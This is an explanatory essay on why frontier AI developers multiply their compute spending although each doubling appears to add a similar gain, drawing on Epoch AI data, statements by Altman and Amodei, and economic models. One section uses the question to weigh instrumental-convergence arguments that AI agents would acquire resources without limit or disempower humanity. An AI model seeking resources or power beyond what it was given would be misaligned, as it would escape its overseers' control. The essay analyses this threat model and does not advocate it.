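# Why AI Developers Multiply Their Compute Spending When Each Doubling Adds About the Same Gain

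## What AI developers spend on compute and what a logarithmic return is

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence. Analysts count it in arithmetic operations or in the specialized chips that perform them. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. To train the model, its developer runs batches of examples through it and adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. The arithmetic this takes is called training compute. Every answer the finished model produces takes more arithmetic, called inference compute, whether the answer goes to a paying customer or to the developer's own staff.

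Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. Most public estimates of their compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The Google and Meta labs use their parent companies' much larger fleets of chips, which are also needed for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

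### A training run, a fleet of chips and a bill

Accounts of AI's growth often confuse the compute used in one training run with a company's total compute or the dollars it spends. These grow at different rates, and only some of the spending goes toward making a model more capable.

A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to create it. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

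A company's total compute is the capacity of all the chips it has running at a given moment, for every purpose. Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI converts them into the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI's lead is probable but not certain.

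Developers use much of this capacity for work other than training flagship models. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at once. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development (R&D) compute for experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, it divided its total compute about evenly between inference and R&D. R&D's share had been larger in 2024, so OpenAI's R&D compute grew more slowly in 2025 than its total compute.

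Spending is a poor guide to how much computing capacity a developer has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) draws on press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, while Anthropic spent $2.5 billion and then $6.8 billion. Anthropic therefore spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025. Yet in a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data center capacity at the end of that year at 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of its own 1.9. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the custom chips that Amazon and Google make. Its chips may also do less work per watt, and OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capacity may be inaccurate.

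Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's $6.8 billion in compute spending to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. Inference spending rises when a company gains customers, even if its models don't change, so growth in total spending doesn't directly measure how hard a developer is pushing for more capability.

### How fast each quantity grows

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
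|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4× | about 6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Chip price-performance, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The figures for training compute, training cost and chips come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026. Price-performance, the amount of computing power one dollar buys, hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

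Compute can grow faster than cost because the price-performance of chips improves. If training compute rises fivefold in a year and its cost rises 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before, which is close to the measured improvement in chips. With flat budgets, cheaper chips alone would have let a developer double its compute roughly every 1.7 years. The actual doubling time for training runs is 5.2 months, about a quarter of that, and higher spending accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

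Part of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This source of growth may soon end. A developer planning to train for more than about nine months would do better to start later with improved chips and methods, and if the current trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027.

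The fivefold figure carries a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. The difference compounds quickly, since six years at 4× multiplies compute about 4,000 times and six years at 6× about 47,000 times. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. The estimated annual rate has held up fairly well as data came in. Using models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI had put it at four- to fivefold.

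The newest spending estimate comes from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which Epoch AI published on November 18, 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate close to $40 billion. Growth averaged fourfold a year but was uneven. Together with the 2023 figure, press-reported totals for 2024 and 2025 imply that spending rose almost sixfold in 2024 and only 2.7-fold in 2025, before growth sped up again. OpenAI's spending seems to be growing more steadily. It rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, and the company has committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

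Some of the 2026 figures come from company filings. Anthropic disclosed its costs in the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The prospectus also lists hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments for future capacity, under contracts that run for up to 20 years. These commitments should be counted separately from money already spent.

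Evidence on individual training runs has become much scarcer. Developers of closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, rarely publish training compute, and Epoch AI cautioned in May 2026 that it had limited data on such models beyond early 2025. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released a few months later, Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ but labels the figure "Speculative". It inferred the figure from the model's likely size relative to earlier ones, and the probable range spans a factor of four.

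Informal estimates, the only ones available for the models of 2026, put the largest runs at about 10²⁷ operations. An H100 has a rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 200,000 of them running at 40% of that speed for three months would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. This is a little over twice the Grok 4 figure and somewhat less than growth of 5× a year would give. The shortfall could be real, or it could come entirely from the guesses about chips, duration and efficiency. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported up to early 2025 and an extrapolation after that, although the growth in spending is visible well into 2026.

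Better data may come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the public cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories and proposes regular reporting on, among other things, how a developer allocates its compute.

### What a logarithmic return is

A return is logarithmic when every doubling of the input adds the same amount to the output. The table shows the simplest case, in arbitrary units.

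| Spending | Total gain | Extra spending for the latest step | Gain per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 1/8 |

The gain here is the base-2 logarithm of spending, which is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to the amount spent. More generally, if each doubling adds a gain of *g* and compute starts at *C*₀, then increasing compute to *C* yields a gain of *g* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀).

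On a logarithmic curve, the gain from one more unit of spending is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so a developer at 16 units gets half as much from the next small increase as it did at 8. The total gain still has no ceiling, because each doubling adds as much as the last one did, although it costs twice as much. On a curve that levels off, further spending would eventually add almost nothing.

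A logarithmic curve also means that exponential growth in compute produces steady gains. Fivefold growth in a year is about 2.3 doublings, so a developer that keeps up that pace makes the same gain every year. The 10,000-fold increase since 2020 is about 13 doublings, and so about 13 equal gains. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, so each year's gain costs about 3.5 times as much as the previous year's.

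The idea that AI follows such a curve comes from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's error or score from its compute, data or size. Researchers disagree about how well a logarithmic curve describes capability. The curve also doesn't show how much money the gains in the table are worth. Each equal rise in a test score could be worth as much to a buyer as the last one, or less, or more.

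### Why the case matters

Some arguments about advanced AI start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including resources. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to corner a market could both use money and computing power. If the thesis is right, a great deal depends on how much of these resources each agent would want. Suppose an agent's returns were logarithmic, so that each doubling of its resources added about the same gain. One argument is that it would stop early, because a modest stock would give it most of what it could reasonably get and each further step would take twice the resources of the last. The opposing argument is that it would keep doubling, because the next step always adds something and an agent with no better use for its resources has no reason to forgo that gain. Frontier developers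 seem to face this choice in practice. Their returns appear to be roughly logarithmic, and they have kept multiplying their compute through more than a dozen doublings.

Four things could explain why AI developers keep multiplying their compute spending. They may have resource appetite, meaning they are willing to keep multiplying a resource and there is no level at which they would choose to stop. Logarithmic returns may instead give them a stopping point, where one more dollar of spending returns exactly one dollar of value, and they have not yet reached it. Customers may pay so much more for each equal step in capability that the growing bill remains a sound investment. Or each company may be spending to keep its place against its competitors, and would spend less if they did.

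## The case that the spending shows an open-ended appetite

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability. An actor that values all of these gains equally always has the same reason to double again. Frontier developers know their own returns better than anyone else, and after more than a dozen doublings they are still doubling. On this reading, they have an open-ended appetite for resources, and an AI agent with similar returns would have one too.

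The high price of each doubling strengthens the argument. Training costs keep rising, and the companies that pay them answer to lenders and shareholders and have other uses for the money. If they keep doubling their compute despite these constraints, an AI agent that could acquire resources cheaply seems even less likely to stop.

The premises of this argument come from several authors, none of whom infers how AI agents would behave from what developers spend. The essayist Nicholas Carr, whom Nielsen (2026) quotes in *Is AI the Paperclip?*, reasons in the other direction. He treats the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns all available resources into paperclips, as a fable about the people now "madly harvesting the world's resources" to improve AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites rising spending as evidence that returns are diminishing and that AI is not yet improving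 itself. Annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains would shrink near the top in any case. Neither explanation establishes how much compute developers would ultimately want.

### Why steady progress takes exponential growth

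Suppose that each doubling of compute adds a gain *g*, and that a developer starting from compute *C*₀ wants capability to rise by *r* units every year. After *t* years it needs a total gain of *rt*, which means

*g* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀) = *rt*, and therefore *C* = *C*₀ × 2^(*rt*/*g*).

Compute has to double *r*/*g* times a year. The developers' fivefold annual growth is log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings a year. The table shows what other rates of progress would require.

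| Gains per year | Growth in compute per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.49× | 7× |
| 1 | 2× | 32× |
| 2.3 | 5× | about 3,100× |
| 4.6 | 25× | about 9.8 million× |

Adding a constant amount of compute each year would produce smaller gains each year. A developer that went from 1 unit to 2, then to 3, then to 4 would get the gain from one doubling in the first year, 0.58 of that gain in the second, 0.42 in the third and 0.14 in the tenth. If progress follows a logarithmic curve, a developer that plans for steady gains from compute must therefore plan to increase its compute exponentially.

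The result depends on the premise that capabilities grow with the logarithm of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a range of possibilities for effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. At one end, capabilities grow linearly while effective compute grows exponentially. At the other, capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, so a developer could make steady progress by adding the same amount of it every year. The result also depends on how capabilities are measured. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that frontier training compute doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, but it describes capabilities as doubling every seven months. On that measure, a fixed yearly increase in capability would require compute to grow much more slowly than exponentially.

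### Altman's three observations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the developers' side of the argument in a blog post of February 2025, *Three Observations*. He made three claims about the economics of AI:

- The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. It appears that a developer can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get continuous and predictable gains.
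- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use. Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, the price of processing a given amount of text fell about 150-fold.
- The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

Altman concluded from the claim about value that OpenAI saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". The logarithmic claim alone would not support this conclusion. It implies that ten times the resources buy about 3.3 more equal gains, but it doesn't establish what those gains are worth to an investor. If each were worth the same amount, the rising cost of the next one would eventually exceed its value. Altman argues that value grows much faster than capability, so his post is at least as much an argument from commercial value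 as from appetite. His conclusion also covers only the near future, and he makes the effects on society he describes conditional on all three observations continuing to hold.

Falling prices don't explain the spending either. A customer satisfied with today's models could wait a year and pay a tenth as much for the same capability, so falling prices give that customer no reason to pay for a more capable model.

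Altman had come closer to expressing an open-ended appetite the year before. In May 2024 he told students at Stanford that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year, $5 billion or $50 billion, "as long as we can figure out a way to pay the bills" (Fortune, 2024). The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, a difference of 6.6 doublings. Only someone who cares very little about money compared with capability could be indifferent across that range. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 has since reached the top of it. But the remark is weak evidence about the company as a whole. In the same talk Altman said that someone more business-minded at OpenAI was probably worried about the spending, and the investors who cover the bills may not share his indifference.

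### The early bet on scale

Developers believed in scale before they had good measurements of its effects. In *AI's Scale*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) traces the belief to the history of neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI models. For decades, neural networks did worse than rival methods. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their leading proponents, came to think that the problem had been "mainly a question of scale". In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom, and its error rate was 40% lower than the best conventional system's. Until about 2014, a typical research project used no more than eight or so chips. Computing use began to grow exponentially as the work moved from universities to technology companies.

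Sutskever, Altman and Elon Musk were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015. Altman later said the founders had a "religious" level of belief that neural networks would keep improving with scale. AI Singapore's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) reproduces an early email whose writer strongly suspected that compute would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that works at human level in many fields. The writer added that better algorithms were "inert" without scale.

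OpenAI has since said that it realized early in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than its founders thought a nonprofit could raise. According to a Fortune report of March 2024, Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million, and its other donors gave over $90 million. The report also quotes an email in which Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Work on an AI that could play the video game Dota also needed far more compute than expected. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a later release of correspondence, quotes a message of July 12, 2017, in which Sutskever wrote that he expected OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year.

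In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models. As MacKenzie recounts, they found that the models' predictions of the next word improved smoothly with model size, data and compute, with no sign of the trend breaking at the largest scales they tested. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* described OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as having all converged on a "brute-force, growth-driven route".

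This history gives some support to the view that the spending shows an open-ended appetite. OpenAI planned for exponential spending years before it had a commercial product, so customer revenue cannot explain the original commitment. Rivalry with Google might explain it, since the early email also dwells on how much of the field Google already controlled.

Sutskever's message is a bigger problem for this reading, because it also gave an end point. He had reason to believe that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware. In 2025 alone, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute. Renting chips is different from buying them, but the company has clearly passed the scale he had in mind, and its spending is still rising. Perhaps no target was ever going to stop it, or perhaps it had a finite target and underestimated how much compute it would need. A company with a distant goal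 would keep doubling its spending until it reached that goal, and so would a company with an open-ended appetite, so the doublings so far support both explanations equally.

Developers do seem to have some such goal. Axios reports that the companies' leaders expect ever-larger models to start improving themselves one day. MacKenzie similarly suggests that some of the spending comes from a hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI or even superintelligence. People who spend to reach a threshold value most gains as steps toward it, rather than valuing every gain equally. What they would do after crossing it is an open question.

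### From wanting more to choosing exponential growth

If developers valued every gain equally and had no target, they would always prefer more compute to less, but this preference doesn't determine how quickly they would acquire it. A developer that doubled its compute once a decade would also never stop. The exponential result above came from also assuming that developers want a fixed amount of progress every year, and the size of that amount set the growth rate.

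Falling chip prices show how much the case depends on this added premise. Even on a flat budget, a developer could have used cheaper chips to make about 0.6 of a doubling's gain each year, a quarter of the actual pace. Its compute would still have grown exponentially, so an endless appetite for compute doesn't require rising spending. The multiplied spending has to be explained by why developers want gains four times as fast. They may be impatient, or under pressure from customers or rivals.

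The theory of AI agents has a similar gap. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one: that something would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue it, and that the agent would pursue it to an extreme degree. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is far more extreme than buying chips, but his distinction also applies to chips. A logarithmic curve shows that more compute would help an agent, but how much the agent would pursue depends on what else it cares about.

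Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, discuss insatiable desires in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a person's desire for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with the desire to make the world better, which may have no limit. Someone with both desires is insatiable overall. They argue that an AI with many goals would likewise need only one that it could never fully satisfy, and would prefer to put all remaining resources toward it. This is a good reason to doubt that a complicated agent would ever run out of uses for resources, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep acquiring them when that means giving up something else it values. Their example of people who keep improving the world assumes that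 the opportunities look "easy and cheap and fun".

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper with the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom (2012) explains that whether an AI keeps gathering resources depends partly on how much it must use to get them. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, although each check would be worth much less than the one before. It would continue only as long as no other action had a higher expected value. In his main example, a superintelligence builds one self-reproducing space probe, whose copies then collect resources across much of the universe, and the whole process takes little more from the superintelligence than building the first probe. Bostrom adds that for agents without such an efficient method, expansion may often not be worth the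 resources it requires.

Frontier developers have no cheap way to get more compute. To double its compute, a developer must pay for as much again as it already has. Bostrom's argument therefore gives no reason to expect developers to keep expanding. They may do so because their appetite is unusually strong, or because something else makes the expense worthwhile. The second explanation would undercut the inference from developers to AI agents. If revenue or rivalry keeps the companies spending, an agent with neither customers nor competitors would lack their reason to continue, even if it could get more compute cheaply.

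## The case that logarithmic returns set a limit to spending

A developer that weighs gains against spending would stop once the next dollar returned less than a dollar of value, rather than pay for every doubling of compute, however expensive. If returns are logarithmic, the developer would stop at a fixed sum of money.

### Where the next dollar stops paying for itself

Suppose that an amount of compute *C* is worth *K* × ln *C* dollars to a developer. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *K* is a sum of money that sets how much the developer values each gain. Every doubling is then worth *K* × ln 2, or about 0.69*K*. If a unit of compute costs *p* dollars, the developer's net benefit is

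*K* × ln *C* − *pC*.

One more unit adds about *K*/*C* dollars of value and costs *p*. Buying more pays as long as *K*/*C* is greater than *p*, so the best amount of compute is

*C* = *K*/*p*, which costs *pC* = *K*.

The developer should therefore spend exactly *K* dollars. The table shows what happens around that point when *K* is $10 billion.

| Increase in spending | Value added | Extra cost | Net benefit |
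|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion to $5 billion | $6.9 billion | $2.5 billion | +$4.4 billion |
| $5 billion to $10 billion | $6.9 billion | $5 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| $10 billion to $20 billion | $6.9 billion | $10 billion | −$3.1 billion |
| $20 billion to $40 billion | $6.9 billion | $20 billion | −$13.1 billion |

At $5 billion of spending, the next dollar returns $2. At $10 billion it returns $1, and at $20 billion, 50 cents. The developer stops at $10 billion even though another doubling would add as much capability as each earlier one.

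The price of compute doesn't affect the best budget. If the price halves, the developer buys twice as much compute for the same $10 billion. As the price *p* approaches zero, the best amount of compute grows without limit, which matters for an agent that gets resources almost free. Better algorithms don't change the budget either. If a new method lets each operation do the work of three, the compute is worth *K* × ln(3*C*), which equals *K* × ln 3 + *K* × ln *C*. The developer gets a one-time gain of *K* × ln 3, but the next unit of compute adds no more than before.

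Cheaper chips therefore can't explain why the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes the industry's rising spending to the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use so much more of a resource that total use rises. Logarithmic returns rule out this explanation, because a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1% and leaves spending unchanged.

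*K* itself has probably been growing, as it would if customers paid more and more for each gain. Developers could instead have started far below a fixed stopping point and still be climbing toward it, but this is less likely. At 3.5× a year, costs multiply about 1,800 times in six years, so a developer that had only just reached a fixed stopping point would have been getting about $1,800 of value from its last dollar six years earlier. Investors could overlook such a return for a while, especially when nobody knew how well scaling would work, but probably not year after year.

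### The most profitable training budget

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out when a company that sells its model's text should stop increasing its spending. The company chooses how large a model to train, how much data to train it on and how much text to sell. Buyers pay more for a better model's text, but the model costs more to train and run. Each buyer also has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, and the spread of these minimums determines how much demand each improvement adds. In the version that Hao and Merrill consider a reasonable default, the highest price buyers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality.

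For this version, Hao and Merrill calculate that the most profitable training budget can grow by at most 4.11× a year. They use Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 that hardware efficiency grows 1.37× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Since training compute grows 5× a year, they conclude that developers are expanding faster than is profitable. However, the 5× figure is for operations, while their limit applies to dollars. The cost of training grows 3.5× a year, which is below the limit.

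This doesn't show that the spending is profitable, because the limit is only a loose upper bound. Setting the derivative of Hao and Merrill's profit formula to zero gives a much tighter bound. In the logarithmic version, the most profitable training budget never exceeds a fixed sum multiplied by the logarithm of the model's quality. If quality grows exponentially, that ceiling rises by the same number of dollars every year, so the budget cannot keep multiplying. It can still rise slowly, because a better model lets the company charge more and sell more. Hao and Merrill expect that further work could tighten their bounds.

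Like the simpler derivation, the model therefore implies that a profit-seeking company with logarithmic demand and a market of fixed size would not multiply its training budget year after year. But this result depends heavily on the assumed form of demand. If the price rises in direct proportion to quality, the upper bound becomes 7.59× a year. Hao and Merrill also assume that the company has a monopoly, so their model leaves out any spending in response to rivals.

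### Dividing a budget between training and customers

The stopping point assumes that a dollar the developer doesn't spend on compute is still worth a dollar. A growing company may instead put its whole budget into uses that all have diminishing returns. Suppose it has a budget *B*, spends *x* on training and the rest on inference, and gets a value of

*a* × ln *x* + *b* × ln(*B* − *x*),

where *a* and *b* are the weights it puts on the two uses. The best division makes the last dollar equally valuable in both, so *a*/*x* = *b*/(*B* − *x*), and therefore

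*x* = *B* × *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The company spends a fixed share of its budget on each use, including training, whatever the budget's size. With equal weights, it spends half on training. If its budget grows from $10 billion to $100 billion, its training spending grows from $5 billion to $50 billion.

Moderate departures from the best share reduce the combined gain fairly little, but extreme ones reduce it a lot. With equal weights, raising training's share from 50% to 70% adds about half a doubling of training compute and removes about three-quarters of a doubling of inference compute. Raising it from 50% to 95% adds less than one doubling of training compute and removes 3.3 doublings of inference compute.

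The fixed-share rule no longer holds if the company has a good use for money outside compute. Suppose *a* and *b* are $10 billion each and the company can also pay cash to its shareholders. With a budget of $30 billion, it would spend $10 billion on training and $10 billion on inference, then pay out the rest. The rule therefore applies to companies that are short of money relative to their opportunities.

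It also requires logarithmic returns to inference, which is a simplification. Epoch AI points out that, setting price effects aside, a developer can double its output by running twice as many copies of the same model. If every dollar of inference returned a constant $2, the developer would spend a fixed *a*/2 dollars on training and put any further spending into inference.

The share of compute spending that goes to research and development varies widely among developers. It was about 60% at Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI puts it at 79% for the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first three quarters of that year and 95% for Z.ai, also Chinese, in the first half. MiniMax had only $53 million in revenue and Z.ai $27 million, so they had few paying customers to serve.

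### Amodei's argument for restraint

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used logarithmic returns to explain how a developer should spend its money. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center", probably within one to three years. Patel argued that if this was right, Anthropic should want the biggest data center it could get, because the AI's work would be worth trillions of dollars.

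Amodei replied that he was less sure when the revenue would arrive. It could come a year or two after the technology, or possibly five, and developers have to reserve data centers one to two years ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare, Anthropic would have to commit to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. Amodei said nothing could stop the company from going bankrupt if revenue then came to only $800 billion. It would also fail if demand came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He preferred to buy less and risk being unable to serve every customer.

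Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasts this with the plans of larger companies that month. Amazon intended to make $200 billion of capital investments in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. But Amodei said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the biggest players were buying.

An overcommitted company risks bankruptcy whatever the shape of its returns, but logarithmic returns make the gamble less attractive because they limit the reward. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more gains than $300 billion. On a logarithmic curve, the extra $700 billion adds the gain from about 1.7 doublings. Patel answered that it would matter if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said it would not be enough to justify risking the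 company.

Amodei turned to logarithmic returns explicitly when Patel asked why Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028, just when reinvestment should be most valuable. He described an imaginary developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the developer makes a $50 billion profit. Patel objected that this example fixes the training share at half. He argued that if more compute speeds up progress, the developer should put more than half into training and give up the profit.

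Amodei answered that raising the share spent on training from 50% to 70% would give only 1.4 times as much training compute. Each dollar of the extra $20 billion would be worth much less, and the developer might do better to spend it on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He said logarithmic returns lead a company to spend a moderate fraction on training, "not 5%, not 95%".

In Amodei's example, each dollar of inference brings in $3, so moving $20 billion from inference to training would forfeit $60 billion of revenue and turn the $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss. In return, the developer would get about half a doubling of training compute. It could also make the same loss by accident if customers wanted only $90 billion worth of service and the spare chips went to research. For this reason, Amodei thinks that profits in this industry mostly come from underestimating demand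 and losses from overestimating it.

Patel then objected that even with diminishing returns, another genius might be worth a great deal, a question arithmetic can't settle. Under the share rule, he was arguing for a larger weight on training. If *a* were nine times *b*, the best share for training would be 90%. Amodei replied that a company that put everything into training would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for next year's compute, while one that put everything into inference would fall behind and lose its customers. This rules out the extremes but leaves a wide range, and Amodei acknowledged that 50% was only a stylized figure.

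Amodei and Patel also disagreed about whether training budgets would ever level off. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. It earns a profit of $2 billion, but the company loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next model. Amodei expected spending to level off because compute was growing threefold a year and he thought the economy would grow by 10–20% at most. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," he said. Patel countered that AI would make the economy larger. Amodei's limit is plausible, but it comes from the size of the available budget, and he expected the industry to be spending trillions of dollars a year before it reached that limit.

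Anthropic's later accounts fit his description of the risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.286 billion, so compute and infrastructure took about 55% of it. Sacra, a research firm, reports that the ratio of revenue to this expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. The company seems to have ordered too little in advance and then paid extra to catch up. Despite its caution, it planned by October to spend up to $567 billion on compute, as Forlini reported.

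### Whether small spenders catch up

Diminishing returns could also discourage spending by making a lead too short-lived to be worth buying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer whose budget grows every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. They judge each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Their scaling law is

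loss = 1.7 + 1070/*C*^0.155,

where *C* is effective training compute in operations. Loss can approach 1.7 but never reach it.

Both developers start with $1,000. Each year, for both, hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms make compute 2.8 times as effective. The frontier developer also multiplies its investment by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold annually, compared with 3.9-fold for the small developer. These assumptions give the following results.

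| Years from the start | Frontier budget | Small budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

After ten years, the frontier developer spends about 340,000 times as much as its small rival, and its lead is less than half of what it was at its peak. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap would change little if frontier investment stopped growing after five years. With the figures above, a developer that stopped increasing its spending then would spend about $580,000 in year ten instead of $340 million, and its loss would be only about 0.02 higher. If customers value models in proportion to their loss, this is a powerful reason to stop increasing spending.

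A small user who runs an existing model instead of training one catches up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a fixed inference budget can run a model nine times as large each year. Among the real models they studied, cheap commercial ones had been converging on the best, but the gap seemed constant or growing when they compared models by size.

More recent data show small spenders following closely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. But a steady delay doesn't mean the gap is closing, and the developers of leading open models spend far more than $1,000.

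The predicted convergence depends on the floor in the loss curve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, proves that small developers always catch up in the long run on measures with a maximum. On measures without one, provided the curve is reasonably regular, they catch up only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Logarithmic returns grow faster than that, and at the growth rates above, the frontier developer's lead would widen by 1.8 doublings' worth of capability every year.

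*Meek Models* therefore bases its case for a limit on returns that diminish faster than logarithmically. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One wants an AI agent to complete short tasks correctly, and its success rate can't exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually serve this engineer almost as well as expensive ones. The other wants the agent to handle longer and longer tasks and keeps benefiting from the frontier model. Whether continued investment pays depends on which kind of improvement developers can charge for.

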